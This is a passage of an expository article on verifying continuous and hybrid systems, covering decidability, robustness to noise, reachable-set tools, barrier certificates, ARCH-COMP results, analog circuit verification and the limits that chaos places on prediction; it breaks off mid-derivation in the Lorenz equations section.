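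The lamp can do the same things from either value, apart from the exact waiting times. Three modes and six regions make at most 18 combinations, and a search through them shows which modes the lamp can reach. Every path through the lamp's regions matches a real run, unlike in the two-state version of the thermostat, which was an over-approximation that allowed impossible runs.

With several clocks, a region must also record which clock will reach its next whole number first. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of clocks but stays finite. Alur and Dill proved in 1990 that reachability is decidable for all timed automata. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (Bouyer, Brihaye and colleagues, 2020) cites the region graph as a well-known example of a finite partition that preserves the properties to be checked.

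### A computer in the digits of two numbers

A *Turing machine* is a simple model of a computer with finitely many modes and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will halt. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (Bournez and Campagnolo, 2009) credits the physicist Cristopher Moore with showing in 1990 that a smoothly moving system with only three continuous variables can simulate any Turing machine.

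The usual construction first turns the machine into a map that jumps from point to point, then builds a flow that follows the same jumps. The tape goes into the digits of two numbers, *l* and *r*. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, uses base 4, which we can apply with the digit 1 for the symbol 0, the digit 3 for the symbol 1, and the digit 0 for a blank cell:

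1. The first digit of *r* is the symbol under the head, and the next digits are the symbols to its right. If these are 1, 0, 1 and then blanks, *r* is 0.313 in base 4, or 0.859375.
2. The digits of *l* are the symbols to the left of the head, nearest first. If that side is blank, *l* is 0.
3. To read the symbol under the head, multiply *r* by 4 and take the whole part. Here 4*r* is 3.4375, so the digit is 3 and the symbol is 1.
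4. Suppose the machine's rule is to replace this symbol with a 0 and move right. Removing the first digit of *r* leaves 0.4375. The new symbol's digit goes to the front of *l*, which becomes (0 + 1)/4, or 0.25.

A move to the left shifts the digits the other way. For a given mode and given first digits, each step only multiplies *l* and *r* by constants and adds constants. If each mode has its own square in the plane, the machine becomes a *piecewise affine map*, which divides the plane into finitely many boxes and applies one such formula in each. The machine halts exactly when the point enters the square for the halting mode. An algorithm that decided reachability for all these maps would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Mathematicians have since used related ideas to construct fluid flows that can simulate computers.

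The encoding needs unlimited precision. Each move to the right multiplies an error in *r* by 4, so an error of one in a million grows to more than 1 after ten moves to the right. The points for different tapes can also be arbitrarily close together if the tapes are long enough. Blanc proves that the points for two different configurations of a machine confined to *S* cells are at least $4^{-(S+1)}$ apart. If the range from 0 to 1 were a metre long, the points for two tapes that differed only in their 26th cell would be about a quarter of a proton's width apart.

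### Two dimensions and three

Reachability can be undecidable even for very simple flows. In one such class, space is divided into regions with flat sides, and a point moves at a constant velocity within each region. In 1995, Asarin, Maler and Pnueli proved that reachability for these flows is decidable in two dimensions and undecidable in three.

The plane is easier because a path there cannot cross itself. After one loop, the path can only spiral inwards or outwards. It eventually crosses the same boundaries in the same order on every round, and an algorithm can calculate where the spiral leads. In three dimensions, a path can pass over its earlier course, which leaves enough freedom to simulate a Turing machine.

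Similarly small changes can make other decidable problems undecidable. Bournez and Campagnolo report that reachability for timed automata becomes undecidable if two of the clocks are *skewed*, meaning they run at a different speed from ordinary clocks.

These results apply to whole classes of systems, so a particular system in an undecidable class may still be easy to verify, as the thermostat was. The difficulty comes from the Turing machine, which is digital, so the results don't separate continuous systems from digital ones. A continuous system needs very few variables to be this hard, because one real number can store an entire tape.

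### What noise does to the encoding

No physical device can hold a number to a hundred digits, and verification researchers long suspected that undecidability would disappear in realistic systems. To make this precise, suppose a system moves from *x* to *f*(*x*) at each step, and let its ε-perturbed version move to any point within ε of *f*(*x*). The system is *robust* if, for each state it cannot reach, there is some positive ε for which the perturbed version cannot reach that state either.

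A system that starts at 0.5 and halves a number between 0 and 1 at each step never reaches 0.9, even with noise below 0.25. It never reaches exactly 0 either, because half of a positive number is positive. But any noise lets it jump to 0 once it is close enough, so the system is not robust.

In 1999, Fränzle proved that noise makes the search finite when the state stays within a bounded range, a result that Casagrande, Dreossi and Piazza (2012) restate in *Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator*. Suppose the state lies in a unit square and the noise can shift each coordinate by anything less than 0.01. Whenever the exact system returns to within 0.01 of an earlier position, the noisy system can skip the steps in between. If it always skips to the last such return, each skip starts from a position at least 0.01 away from all the earlier ones, and the square has room for only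 10,201 such positions. So within 10,201 steps the noisy system can reach everything the exact system can ever reach. If it cannot reach a bad state in that time, the exact system is safe.

Asarin and Bouajjani showed in 2001 that reachability is decidable for robust systems of several kinds. Blanc and Bournez (2023), in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, extend the result to a wider class. The algorithm alternates between two searches:

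- The first runs the exact system from its starting point and stops with "yes" if it hits the target.
- The second covers the range with cells of size δ. It draws an arrow from one cell to another whenever the system might make that step, with some allowance for noise. If no chain of arrows leads from the start to the target, it stops with "no". Otherwise it halves δ and tries again.

The arrows over-approximate the system, so a "no" is always correct. If the target is unreachable and the system is robust, the target stays unreachable at some noise level ε. Blanc and Bournez prove that the second search succeeds once δ is below ε/(2*L* + 2), where *L* is the Lipschitz constant of *f*. The cells reachable from the start then form an invariant with a safety margin. In the halving example, *L* is 1/2, so cells of size 0.08 are small enough to rule out 0.9.

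For the target 0, neither search ever stops, because the exact system never reaches 0 and every grid has a chain of arrows leading to the cell that contains 0. Yet the proof that 0 is unreachable took one sentence, so a proof can exist even when both searches run forever.

The bounded range is essential. Bournez and Campagnolo report a 2007 result by Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu that polynomial differential equations can simulate Turing machines despite small errors if their variables can grow without limit. The simulation stores the tape as large whole numbers, which are always at least 1 apart. Every real device has a limited range, so this exception matters more to theory than to engineering.

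### Noise that does not help

Other definitions of robustness leave the problem undecidable. Under one of them, a system that accepts a trajectory must also accept all trajectories close enough to it. Henzinger and Raskin proved in 2000 that the major undecidability results for hybrid systems still hold under this definition. The distance that counts as "close enough" can differ between trajectories, so the tolerance can shrink as the encoded tape gets longer. Fränzle's noise, by contrast, has a fixed minimum size, so it blurs every digit beyond a certain place.

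Randomness alone does not restore decidability either. Bouyer and colleagues show that reachability is undecidable for general *stochastic hybrid systems*, which choose waiting times, transitions and new values at random. Such a system can still carry a variable's exact value from one mode to the next. Reachability becomes decidable if every cycle of transitions includes a *strong reset* and the formulas and probability distributions meet some further conditions. A strong reset picks new values without regard to the old ones, so nothing stored in a variable's digits survives a full cycle.

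For these restricted systems, an algorithm can also approximate the probability of reaching a target. It calculates a lower bound, which is the probability that the system reaches the target within *n* steps, and an upper bound, which is 1 minus the probability that by then the system is in a state from which it cannot reach the target. In general, the two bounds need not converge as *n* grows. Suppose a walker starts one step from home and at each step moves away with probability 2/3 and back with probability 1/3. The probability of ever getting home is 1/2, but home is always reachable, so the upper bound stays at 1.

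### A complete proof method

Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, build robustness into the logic used to state the question. A goal can be that the temperature falls below 19 degrees, but not that it equals 19. A strict inequality that is true stays true after a small enough change in the values. Similarly, a controller in a reachability claim cannot test whether *x* equals *v*, but it can test whether *x* is within 0.1 of *v*, which is closer to what a real sensor does.

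Abou El Wafa and Platzer prove that their method is *complete*, meaning that every true reachability statement of this kind has a proof that a program can find. For differential equations, the proof approximates the smooth curve with short straight steps and bounds the error. Suppose a room starts at 20 degrees and cools according to $dx/dt = -0.1x$, and the goal is to prove that it falls below 19. With time steps of 0.1, each step multiplies the temperature by 0.99, giving 18.83 after six steps. Each step adds at most 0.0012 degrees of error and increases the earlier error by at most 1%, so the total error is below 0.008 and the true temperature is below 19. If the goal were to reach exactly 19 degrees, no positive error bound would be small enough.

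The theorem covers claims that a system *can* reach a given state, however long it takes, but it covers safety claims only over bounded stretches without loops. A claim about every run of a loop can express a statement about all whole numbers, and no proof system can prove every true statement of that kind. The method is therefore guaranteed to expose a robustly unsafe system, but not to prove every safe system safe. The theorem doesn't cover the thermostat's guarantee for all time, even though that guarantee is easy to prove.

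### How hard the search is

A decidable problem can still take too long to solve. Blanc and Bournez call a system *polynomially robust* if, for some polynomial *p*, noise of size $2^{-p(n)}$ does not change the reachability answer for any start and target that take *n* bits to write down. If *f* is also Lipschitz and quick to compute, and the range is a bounded box, reachability is in *PSPACE*, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

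With three variables at 20 bits of precision each, there are 2^60 cells, or about 10^18. That is too many to store, but identifying one cell takes only 60 bits. To check whether cell A leads to cell B, an algorithm can try every cell as a halfway point and check each half of the path in the same way. The recursion is 60 levels deep and reuses its memory, so it needs only a few kilobytes, but it would take far too long to run on any computer.

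Blanc proves that the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning that every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it efficiently. The result holds for systems that move in steps, and a version adapted to real-number inputs also covers continuous time. The proof reuses the tape encoding with a limited tape, which keeps configurations a minimum distance apart, so small enough noise cannot make them indistinguishable. With an unlimited tape, no noise level is small enough. This is why robustness removes the undecidability but not this lower limit on difficulty.

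Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists. But reachability is also PSPACE-complete for digital circuits and timed automata. So in the worst case, polynomially robust continuous systems are in the same complexity class as the circuits that engineers routinely verify by exploiting their structure.

Each bit of precision in each variable acts like another flip-flop. Three variables at 20 bits correspond to 60 flip-flops, while the modest fluid simulation with a million cells and four quantities per cell corresponds to 80 million. Blanc's hard cases use few variables but extreme precision. For a tape of 100 cells, the proof allows noise of at most about 10^-271 of the range. No physical system has so little noise, so in practice the number of variables is likely to matter more than the number of digits.

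### Why nobody can check for robustness first

Casagrande and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide whether a given hybrid system is robust. When robustness fails for a particular start and target, the exact system by definition does not reach the target, although every noisy version does. An algorithm that detected such cases could therefore answer "no" to them. Combined with the two searches, which would find the answer in all other cases, it would decide every reachability question, including the halting problem.

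An analyst can only start the searches and wait. Any answer the searches return is correct, whether or not the system is robust. If they have returned none after a week, the safety margin may be tiny or zero, and no general method can determine which. Software tools therefore usually stop at a fixed precision or time limit and may report the result as undecided.

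## How are continuous systems verified in practice?

Engineers verify continuous systems with five main methods, which fail in different ways. None settles every question, because reachability is undecidable in general.

A weight on a spring can illustrate most of them. If *x* is its position and *v* its velocity, in suitable units, then $dx/dt = v$ and $dv/dt = -x$. With friction, the second equation becomes $dv/dt = -x - v$.

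### Reachable sets

A simulator follows one trajectory, while a reachable-set tool follows a set of states. The user supplies the equations, the possible starting states, a time limit and the states to avoid. For each short time step, the tool computes a set that contains every state the system could be in during that step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the time limit. If one does, either the system can actually reach an unsafe state or the computed set is too large, and the user has to try again with finer settings.

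The simplest sets are boxes, with one interval for each variable. Boxes take little computation, but they can grow even when the true set does not. Without friction, the spring's equations rotate every point of the (*x*, *v*) plane around the origin at the same speed. Suppose the weight starts in the square where *x* and *v* both lie between −1 and 1. After an eighth of a turn, the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. The tool computes the next step from that whole box, including corners that no trajectory reaches, so each further eighth of a turn widens the box by the same factor. After a full turn, the true square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide.

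This is the *wrapping effect*, and shorter steps make it worse. With 100 steps per turn, the box becomes 366 times as wide, and the factor approaches $e^{2\pi}$, about 535, as the steps shrink.

Most current tools avoid this by using other shapes. A *zonotope* is a centre *c* plus a list of vectors $g_i$, and it contains every point

$$c + \alpha_1 g_1 + \dots + \alpha_p g_p, \qquad -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1.$$

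The square is a zonotope with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). To rotate it, the tool rotates the two vectors, and the result is exactly the rotated square. The same works for any linear equations. But if the system has an uncertain input, every step adds vectors to the list, so the tool must occasionally merge some of them, which brings back a little wrapping.

Nonlinear equations bend sets into curved shapes, which zonotopes fit poorly because their sides are flat. A *Taylor model* can represent curved sets because it describes the state as a polynomial in the starting values and time, plus an interval that bounds the error. The tool JuliaReach first computes a polynomial without a guaranteed error bound, then picks an error interval and checks mathematically that the true solution stays within that interval of the polynomial. If the check fails, JuliaReach widens the interval or shortens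 the time step. Tucker's proof about the Lorenz attractor also relied on rigorous computations with sets.

Reachable-set tools have most trouble with strongly nonlinear equations and large starting sets. Each year several teams run their tools on shared problems in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-variable model of enzyme activity in which each variable starts within 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 of a given value. The tool CORA took 9 seconds on the smallest range and 242 on the largest. DynIbex took 12 seconds and 1,942, and had to split the largest range into 64 pieces. JuliaReach took about 5 seconds on each range. On a pair of coupled oscillators, CORA's developers split the starting set into 13 parts and added artificial boundaries to shrink the sets along the way, because the sets would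 otherwise have "exploded".

### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* proves safety without following the system through time. It is a function *B* of the state that meets three conditions:

1. *B* ≤ 0 at every starting state.
2. *B* > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. $dB/dt \le 0$ at every state, when the state changes as the equations prescribe.

*B* starts at or below zero and never increases, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

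Suppose the weight with friction starts with $x^2 + v^2 \le 1$ and must never reach *x* = 2 or beyond. The function $B = x^2 + v^2 - 2$ works. At the start it is at most −1. When *x* is at least 2, it is at least 2. And

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = 2xv + 2v(-x-v) = -2v^2,$$

which is never positive. The weight is therefore safe for all time, and nobody had to solve the equations. A simpler guess, $B = x^2 - 2$, meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because $dB/dt = 2xv$ is positive whenever the weight moves outwards.

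Finding *B* is the hard part. A common approach starts with a polynomial whose coefficients are unknown and searches for values that make each condition a sum of squares, such as $2v^2$, because a sum of squares cannot be negative. Efficient optimisation methods exist for this search, but the number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 4 has 70 coefficients in 4 variables, 10,626 in 20 variables and about 4.6 million in 100. Some polynomials are never negative and yet are not sums of squares, so the search can miss a valid certificate, and a failed search proves nothing about the system. The optimiser works with rounded numbers, so a careful user checks the conditions again with exact arithmetic.

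PRoTECT, a tool that searches for barrier certificates, was one of six entrants in the nonlinear category of the 2026 ARCH-COMP (Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

### Theorem proving for differential equations

A theorem prover takes the equations and the specification as a logical formula and builds a proof from axioms, with or without human help. KeYmaera X does this for hybrid systems. Many of its proofs use the same method as a barrier certificate: they differentiate a quantity and show that it cannot change in the wrong direction.

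One ARCH-COMP problem shows how well this can work. Three chemicals react according to

$$\dot x = -\alpha x + \beta yz, \quad \dot y = \alpha x - \beta yz - \gamma y^2, \quad \dot z = \gamma y^2,$$

and the tools had to bound the total *x* + *y* + *z* after 40 units of time. The right-hand sides add up to zero, so the total never changes. KeYmaera X proved this in half a second, for all values of the constants and for all time. The reachable-set tools needed between 69 seconds and an hour and three-quarters for each choice of constants, and all they could show was that the total stayed within a range narrower than 0.00001.

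KeYmaera X needed 23 million proof steps and almost four minutes to cover 0.1 of the required 20 time units on the enzyme model. Its developers call the procedure it used an early preview.

Removing derivatives from a proof usually leaves a set of inequalities between real numbers. For polynomials, an algorithm can always decide whether these hold, but Denman (2017), in *Automated verification of continuous and hybrid dynamical systems*, identifies its doubly exponential complexity as the main obstacle. For example, $2^{2^n}$ is 256 for three variables and about 1.8 × 10^19 for six. Sines and exponentials make the problem undecidable in general. MetiTarski, the prover Denman used, reduces such problems to polynomial ones, which can work for particular inequalities but not for all of them.

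### Grids

Another method approximates the continuous system with a finite one that a model checker can handle. The user supplies the equations, a bounded region and a box size. The tool then builds an over-approximation of the system by dividing the region into boxes and adding transitions between them, as in the grid search for robust systems. The model checker can check any specification it could check for a circuit, including ones that require something to happen eventually.

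With 100 boxes per variable, two variables need 10,000 boxes, four need 100 million and ten need 10^20. Tools can use fewer boxes by making them small only where the motion changes quickly from place to place, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

The extra behaviour can also prevent a proof. Take two neighbouring boxes near *x* = 1, each 0.04 wide, that both include zero velocity. A weight can cross from the left box to the right one with a small positive velocity and cross back with a small negative one, so the finite model has transitions in both directions and allows a run that alternates between the boxes forever. The real weight accelerates towards the centre and leaves both boxes after about 0.04 units of time, but a model checker given only the transitions cannot prove that the weight ever returns to the centre.

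### Delta-complete solvers

The solvers that check digital designs look for bits that make a formula true. Gao, Avigad and Clarke proposed in 2012 a version for real numbers that tolerates a small error δ, which the user chooses. The formula states that some allowed start leads to an unsafe state within a bounded time. The solver divides the possible values into boxes, discards those in which interval arithmetic shows that the formula is false, and splits the rest. It stops with one of two answers:

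- "Safe" means that the formula has no solution, and this is exact.
- "δ-unsafe" means that the formula has a solution if every inequality in it is loosened by δ.

A room that starts at 20 degrees and cools according to $dx/dt = -0.1x$ is at about 18.097 degrees after one unit of time. Suppose anything below 18.09 is unsafe. With δ = 0.001, the solver must return "safe", because the temperature also stays above 18.091. With δ = 0.01, it may return "δ-unsafe", because the temperature falls below 18.10. The user must then either try a smaller δ or accept that a margin of less than a hundredth of a degree is too thin anyway.

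The solver always stops if the variables and the time are bounded, because either answer is acceptable in close cases. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. In *Verifying Robust Frequency Domain Properties of Non Linear Oscillators using SMT*, Ul Asad, Jones and Surre apply a related solver, which combines logical search with differential equations, to the frequencies an oscillator produces.

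### The largest problems solved

The largest system in the latest ARCH-COMP results is a block of material that is hot in one corner. A grid of 50 × 50 × 50 points turns the heat equation into 125,000 linear equations, and the task is to find the highest temperature at the centre. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool CORA took 1,193 seconds. JuliaReach took 3,180 seconds on a version that checks only separate moments in time. Neither tool has a result for the version with a million points.

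This problem is easier than the number of equations suggests, because the only uncertainty is the starting temperature of the hot corner, which is between 0.9 and 1.1. The equations are linear, so the temperature at the centre is proportional to that starting temperature, and 1.1 always gives the hottest result. The tools also need only one of the 125,000 temperatures, so they can avoid storing a full table of how every point affects every other, which would take 125 gigabytes.

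Randomly generated problems are a better guide to ordinary use. The organisers create them on the competition server, so developers cannot tune their tools in advance. The organisers also place the unsafe states close to the reachable ones. CORA took 27 seconds to solve one problem with 5,000 variables, uncertain starting values and five uncertain inputs. JuliaReach did not solve those with 500 variables or more. In all these systems disturbances die away quickly, which keeps the sets of reachable states from growing.

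Some linear systems take longer to verify. For a beam with 2,000 variables and very little damping, JuliaReach needed 4 seconds if the load was uncertain but constant, and 869 seconds if the load could vary arbitrarily by 1%. Switching also makes verification harder, even with few variables. For a four-variable model of a spacecraft approaching a target, CORA took 11 seconds when the craft aborted its approach at exactly 120 minutes, but 239 seconds when it could abort at any time in the first 240 minutes.

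Nonlinear problems are far smaller. The 2025 report by Geretti and colleagues gives these times in seconds:

| Problem | Variables | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft approach, nonlinear version | 4 | 35 | 147 | 110 |
| Two coupled oscillators | 5 | 526 | 990 | 1.5 |
| Enzyme activity, largest starting range | 7 | 242 | 1,942 | 5.1 |
| Car following a planned path | 10 | 150 | 357 | 168 |
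| Power grid with 14 nodes | 42 | 311 | none | none |

The times are not strictly comparable. For the car, for example, JuliaReach covered only disturbances that stay constant.

The power grid has 15 variables that follow differential equations and 27 that other equations fix at each moment. CORA proved that the grid returns to its original range of states after a fault of 0.03 seconds. CORA's developers used knowledge of power systems to divide the grid into two parts for some of the error bounds. DynIbex accepts equations of this type but was too slow, and JuliaReach does not yet support them. The competition has a separate category for neural network controllers.

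### Analog circuits

An analog circuit usually has one state variable for each capacitor or inductor that significantly affects its behavior. Many useful circuits have only a few state variables, so they look like good candidates for verification, and researchers have been trying to verify them for more than thirty years.

Kurshan and McMillan (1991), in *Analysis of digital circuits through symbolic reduction*, modelled digital circuits with continuous voltages. They extracted a finite model so that a property proved of it also holds for the continuous circuit, over a whole range of input signals.

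In *Model Checking Algorithms for Analog Verification*, Hartong, Hedrich and Barke (2002) applied grids to circuits that are meant to be analog. Their examples were a switching circuit with one state variable, and a filter and an oscillator with two each. For the filter, they asked which voltages the capacitors could reach if the input varied in any way between −2 and 2 volts. Building the finite model took about three hours on a 300 MHz workstation, after which each question took seconds or minutes to check. For the oscillator, model checking showed that the current rises and falls forever from almost every starting state. The exceptions were the states in the middle of the state plane and some at its border.

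These results are not proofs, because the prototype could miss a transition. It followed only 5 to 8 random points to decide where the trajectories from a box could go. Hartong and colleagues describe two sound alternatives, one based on interval arithmetic and the other on Lipschitz constants, but had not implemented either.

Little (2008) reports in *Efficient Modeling and Verification of Analog/Mixed-Signal Circuits Using Labeled Hybrid Petri Nets* that formal methods found bugs that standard simulations had missed. In one example, an integrator's output should rise and fall by equal amounts, at 20 millivolts per microsecond. Manufacturing differences can change that rate to 18 or 22, and simulations at any one fixed rate look normal. But if the output rises at 22 and falls at 18, it drifts upwards on every cycle until the amplifier saturates.

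### An oscillator that may not start

Engineers at the chip company Rambus posed the best-known problem in the field. Their oscillator contains a ring with an even number of inverters, plus extra inverters that link opposite points of the ring in pairs. It is easy to show that the oscillator keeps running once it has started, but some real chips failed to start, despite extensive simulation. In 2011, Zhang, Yang and colleagues likewise reported a four-stage oscillator that locked up when they tested the manufactured chip (*Stable Equilibrium State Analysis of the Differential Ring Oscillator*).

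The failure depends on the relative sizes of the inverters. If those in the ring are much stronger, the ring can settle into a fixed pattern of alternating 0s and 1s. If the linking inverters are much stronger, each pair acts like a memory cell and holds its value. The circuit oscillates only when neither group overpowers the other.

*Oscillator Verification with Probability One* (Yan and Greenstreet, 2012) verifies a two-stage oscillator with four voltages. Dividing each voltage range into 16 intervals gives 65,536 boxes. Computing the reachable set from one box takes at least ten minutes, so doing this for every box would have taken at least 450 days.

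Yan and Greenstreet reduced this by describing each pair of opposite voltages by its sum and its difference. They divided the space into a grid of boxes, used a fast, crude analysis to delete the boxes that no trajectory enters, and repeated this on finer grids until 0.45% of the space was left. In that remaining space the sums were almost constant, so they could treat the sums as a small error and follow only the two differences. Computing the reachable sets then took less than five minutes.

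The remaining obstacle was that no oscillator can start oscillating from every state. It can in principle stay balanced forever, just as a flip-flop can hover between 0 and 1. A reachable-set tool cannot rule this out, because any box around the balance point contains states that never leave the box. Yan and Greenstreet instead proved that these states form a set of lower dimension, like a line in a plane, so a random starting state has probability zero of being one of them. This let them verify the oscillator when the linking inverters are between 0.67 and 2 times the size of those in the ring.

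*Verifying Inevitability of Oscillation in Ring Oscillators Using the Deductive SOS-QE Approach* (Ul Asad and Jones, 2016) replaces the reachable sets with three functions similar to barrier certificates. The first shows that every trajectory enters a central region, the second that almost every trajectory leaves the neighbourhood of the balance point, and the third that the trajectories in between approach the desired oscillation. An optimiser proposes each function and an exact method checks it. The proof holds for unlimited time, but the user needs to know in advance where the oscillation lies.

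### Why industry still simulates

Companies check most analog blocks by simulating them under many manufacturing and operating conditions. Designers first try the extremes, which they call *corners*. Five kinds of transistor (typical, fast, slow and two mixtures), three supply voltages and three temperatures make 45 combinations. Designers then run hundreds or thousands of simulations in which each transistor varies at random. A block that passes a thousand runs could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%. That rate may be acceptable for a single amplifier, but a chip with 100 such blocks would be faulty 26% of the time.

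These simulations vary the transistors much more thoroughly than the starting state. Designers often set the initial voltages to help the simulator find a solution, and this can hide the kind of state in which the Rambus oscillator gets stuck. In 2012, Yan and Greenstreet wrote that analog and mixed-signal bugs caused a large share of chip redesigns in industry, while digital design had become relatively free of errors.

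Formal tools have nevertheless spread slowly in analog design, partly because, as Little notes, simulation by experts worked well for many years. An analog block may have only a few dozen transistors, and its designer often understands each one. Formal analysis also takes much more work than simulating the same circuit, and its bounds may be too loose to use. If an amplifier's gain must be within 1% of its target, a proof that it is within 5% is of little help.

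The specifications are also harder to write in a form the tools accept. Analog designers care about noise, distortion and how quickly an output can change. The language Hartong and colleagues used could not express delays or rates of change.

Analog circuits are also harder to model. A digital designer writes the transition relation, but an analog designer relies on transistor equations that the chip factory has fitted to measurements. These equations are long and far from polynomial, so most verification tools need a simplified version, and somebody has to show that it is accurate enough. Building such a model by hand is complicated and error-prone, so Little generated models automatically from simulations. Such models can leave out behaviour that did not appear in the simulations.

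Digital tools also work on almost any design, because every logic circuit reduces to the same kind of formula. The analog successes depended more on the particular circuit. Using sums and differences simplified the ring oscillator because its two halves mirror each other, but an asymmetrical circuit would need a different simplification.

Many chips combine analog and digital parts. To check a whole chip, engineers commonly replace each analog block with a simple model that the digital tools can handle. They then compare each model with the transistor circuit it replaces, usually by simulation.

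## What does chaos rule out, and what can still be proved?

Simulators and reachable-set tools both follow a system forward in time, and chaos limits how far ahead either can usefully look. The standard example is a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a crude model of the atmosphere:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

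The state traces a butterfly shape, looping around one wing a few times before switching to the other. Nobody can predict the switches far in advance, but mathematicians have proved several properties of these equations that hold for all time.

### The prediction horizon

Take two trajectories that start very close together, and let $\delta(t)$ be the distance between them. The Lyapunov exponent is

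$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\delta(t)}{\delta(0)},$$

where the starting distance is infinitesimal, so that the trajectories never get far apart. Oeri and Goluskin (2022), in *Convex computation of maximal Lyapunov exponents*, explain that a system with *n* variables can have up to *n* different exponents, depending on the direction of the initial difference. Almost every direction gives the largest one.

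A small error $\delta_0$ in the starting state therefore grows roughly like $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$. It reaches a tolerance Δ after a time

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

For the Lorenz equations, λ is about 0.906, so an error of 10^-16 grows to size 1 after about 41 units of time. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy in the starting state adds only about 2.5 units. In *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming*, Goluskin (2016) simulated a trajectory that made more than 13 million loops in 10 million units of time. At that rate, the trajectory makes about 53 loops in 41 units.

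A better forecasting method cannot remove this limit, because it comes from error in measuring the starting state. Schötz and Boers (2025), in *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data*, tested how long forecasts of the Lorenz equations stay accurate. Forecasts from a standard solver using 64-bit numbers stayed accurate for about 35 units of time, close to what the formula predicts. Forecasts from a method that learned the motion from data with 512-bit precision stayed accurate for about 116. By the formula, that requires a starting error of around 10^-46, far smaller than any physical measurement can achieve.

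The exponent is an average, and errors can grow much faster near some states. Near the origin, an unstable equilibrium of the Lorenz system, they grow at a rate of about 11.8. A forecast that passes close to the origin can therefore go wrong sooner than the formula predicts.

### A computer that always ends at zero

The *doubling map* shows the same growth and is simple enough to work out by hand. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4 and then 0.8. In binary, each step removes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest one place left.

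An interval of starting values doubles in width at every step. If we know the starting value only to within an interval 0.001 wide, the result could be anywhere between 0 and 1 after ten steps. A reachable-set tool would be correct to report this range, because the true set of possible values grows that much. In the rotating square example, the box grew because the tool used the wrong shape.

When a computer simulates the map in double precision, the usual 64-bit format, the sequence always ends at 0. The format stores a number between 1/2 and 1 with 53 binary digits, and each step removes one digit, so every such number reaches exactly 0 within 53 steps and stays there. Starting from 0.7, the true sequence repeats 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 forever, but the computer's sequence reaches 0 at step 52. A true sequence reaches 0 only if it starts from a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2. Every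 number the computer can store is such a fraction, although a number chosen at random has probability zero of being one.

The computer makes no rounding errors after it stores the first number, but the long-run average it computes is 0, while the true average is 1/2 for almost every starting value. *When Chaos Meets Computers* reports that the *tent map*, the folding rule from the discussion of testing, collapses in the same way even at high precision.

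In most chaotic simulations, the damage is less obvious. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, ran every single-precision number between 0 and 1, over a billion of them, through four chaotic maps, including the *logistic map*, which replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Different numbers often round to the same result and stay identical from then on. After 100 steps of the logistic map, fewer than a million different values were left.

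This can distort averages well before the simulation visibly repeats itself. Ah-Weng and Coveney found that running a simulation longer can make its averages worse, and they suggest collecting statistics from many shorter runs instead.

### Shadowing

A simulation of a chaotic system soon departs from the true trajectory with the same starting state. It may still stay close to a different true trajectory, called a *shadow*. For the doubling map this is easy to prove. Treat 0 and 1 as the same point, and suppose that every computed step is wrong by at most δ. Choose the shadow so that it agrees with the simulation at the last step, then work backwards. Going back one step halves the existing gap and adds at most δ/2, so the gap is never more than

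$$\frac{\delta}{2}+\frac{\delta}{4}+\frac{\delta}{8}+\dots = \delta.$$

The errors that ruin a forecast shrink when traced back to the starting value. *The Bootstrap for Dynamical Systems* (2021) relies on this when it adds random bits to stop simulated maps from collapsing. Each step of the doubling map leaves the last binary place empty, and a random bit can fill it. The computer then follows the true sequence from a starting value whose first 53 binary digits are the original ones and whose later digits are random.

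The *shadowing lemma* extends this to *hyperbolic* systems, in which every small difference splits into a part that grows and a part that shrinks, both at rates that stay above a fixed positive minimum. *Shadowing Lemma and Chaotic Orbit Determination* (2015) credits Anosov and Bowen with proving that simulations of invertible hyperbolic maps have shadows of any length if the error at each step is small enough.

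Most chaotic systems of physical interest are not hyperbolic, as *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020) points out. Often the number of growing directions changes along the trajectory. The shadow's position depends on earlier errors in directions that shrink differences, and on later errors in directions that magnify them, as in the backward calculation above. If a direction switches from shrinking to growing, the position has to fit both the earlier and the later errors, which is usually not possible for long. *Spatial symmetry invariance of three-dimensional Navier-Stokes turbulence* (2026) cites a system with only two degrees of freedom in which tiny numerical noise can cause errors in the averages that are several orders of magnitude larger than the noise.

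A true trajectory that shadows the computed one perfectly may still be untypical. When the doubling map collapses to 0 on a computer, the computed trajectory matches a true one exactly, but almost no other trajectory behaves that way.

### A ball that no trajectory leaves

A safety proof has to keep every trajectory out of the unsafe states, but it doesn't have to predict any of them. For the Lorenz equations, let *V* be the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38). Differentiating it makes the products of *x* and *y* cancel, which leaves

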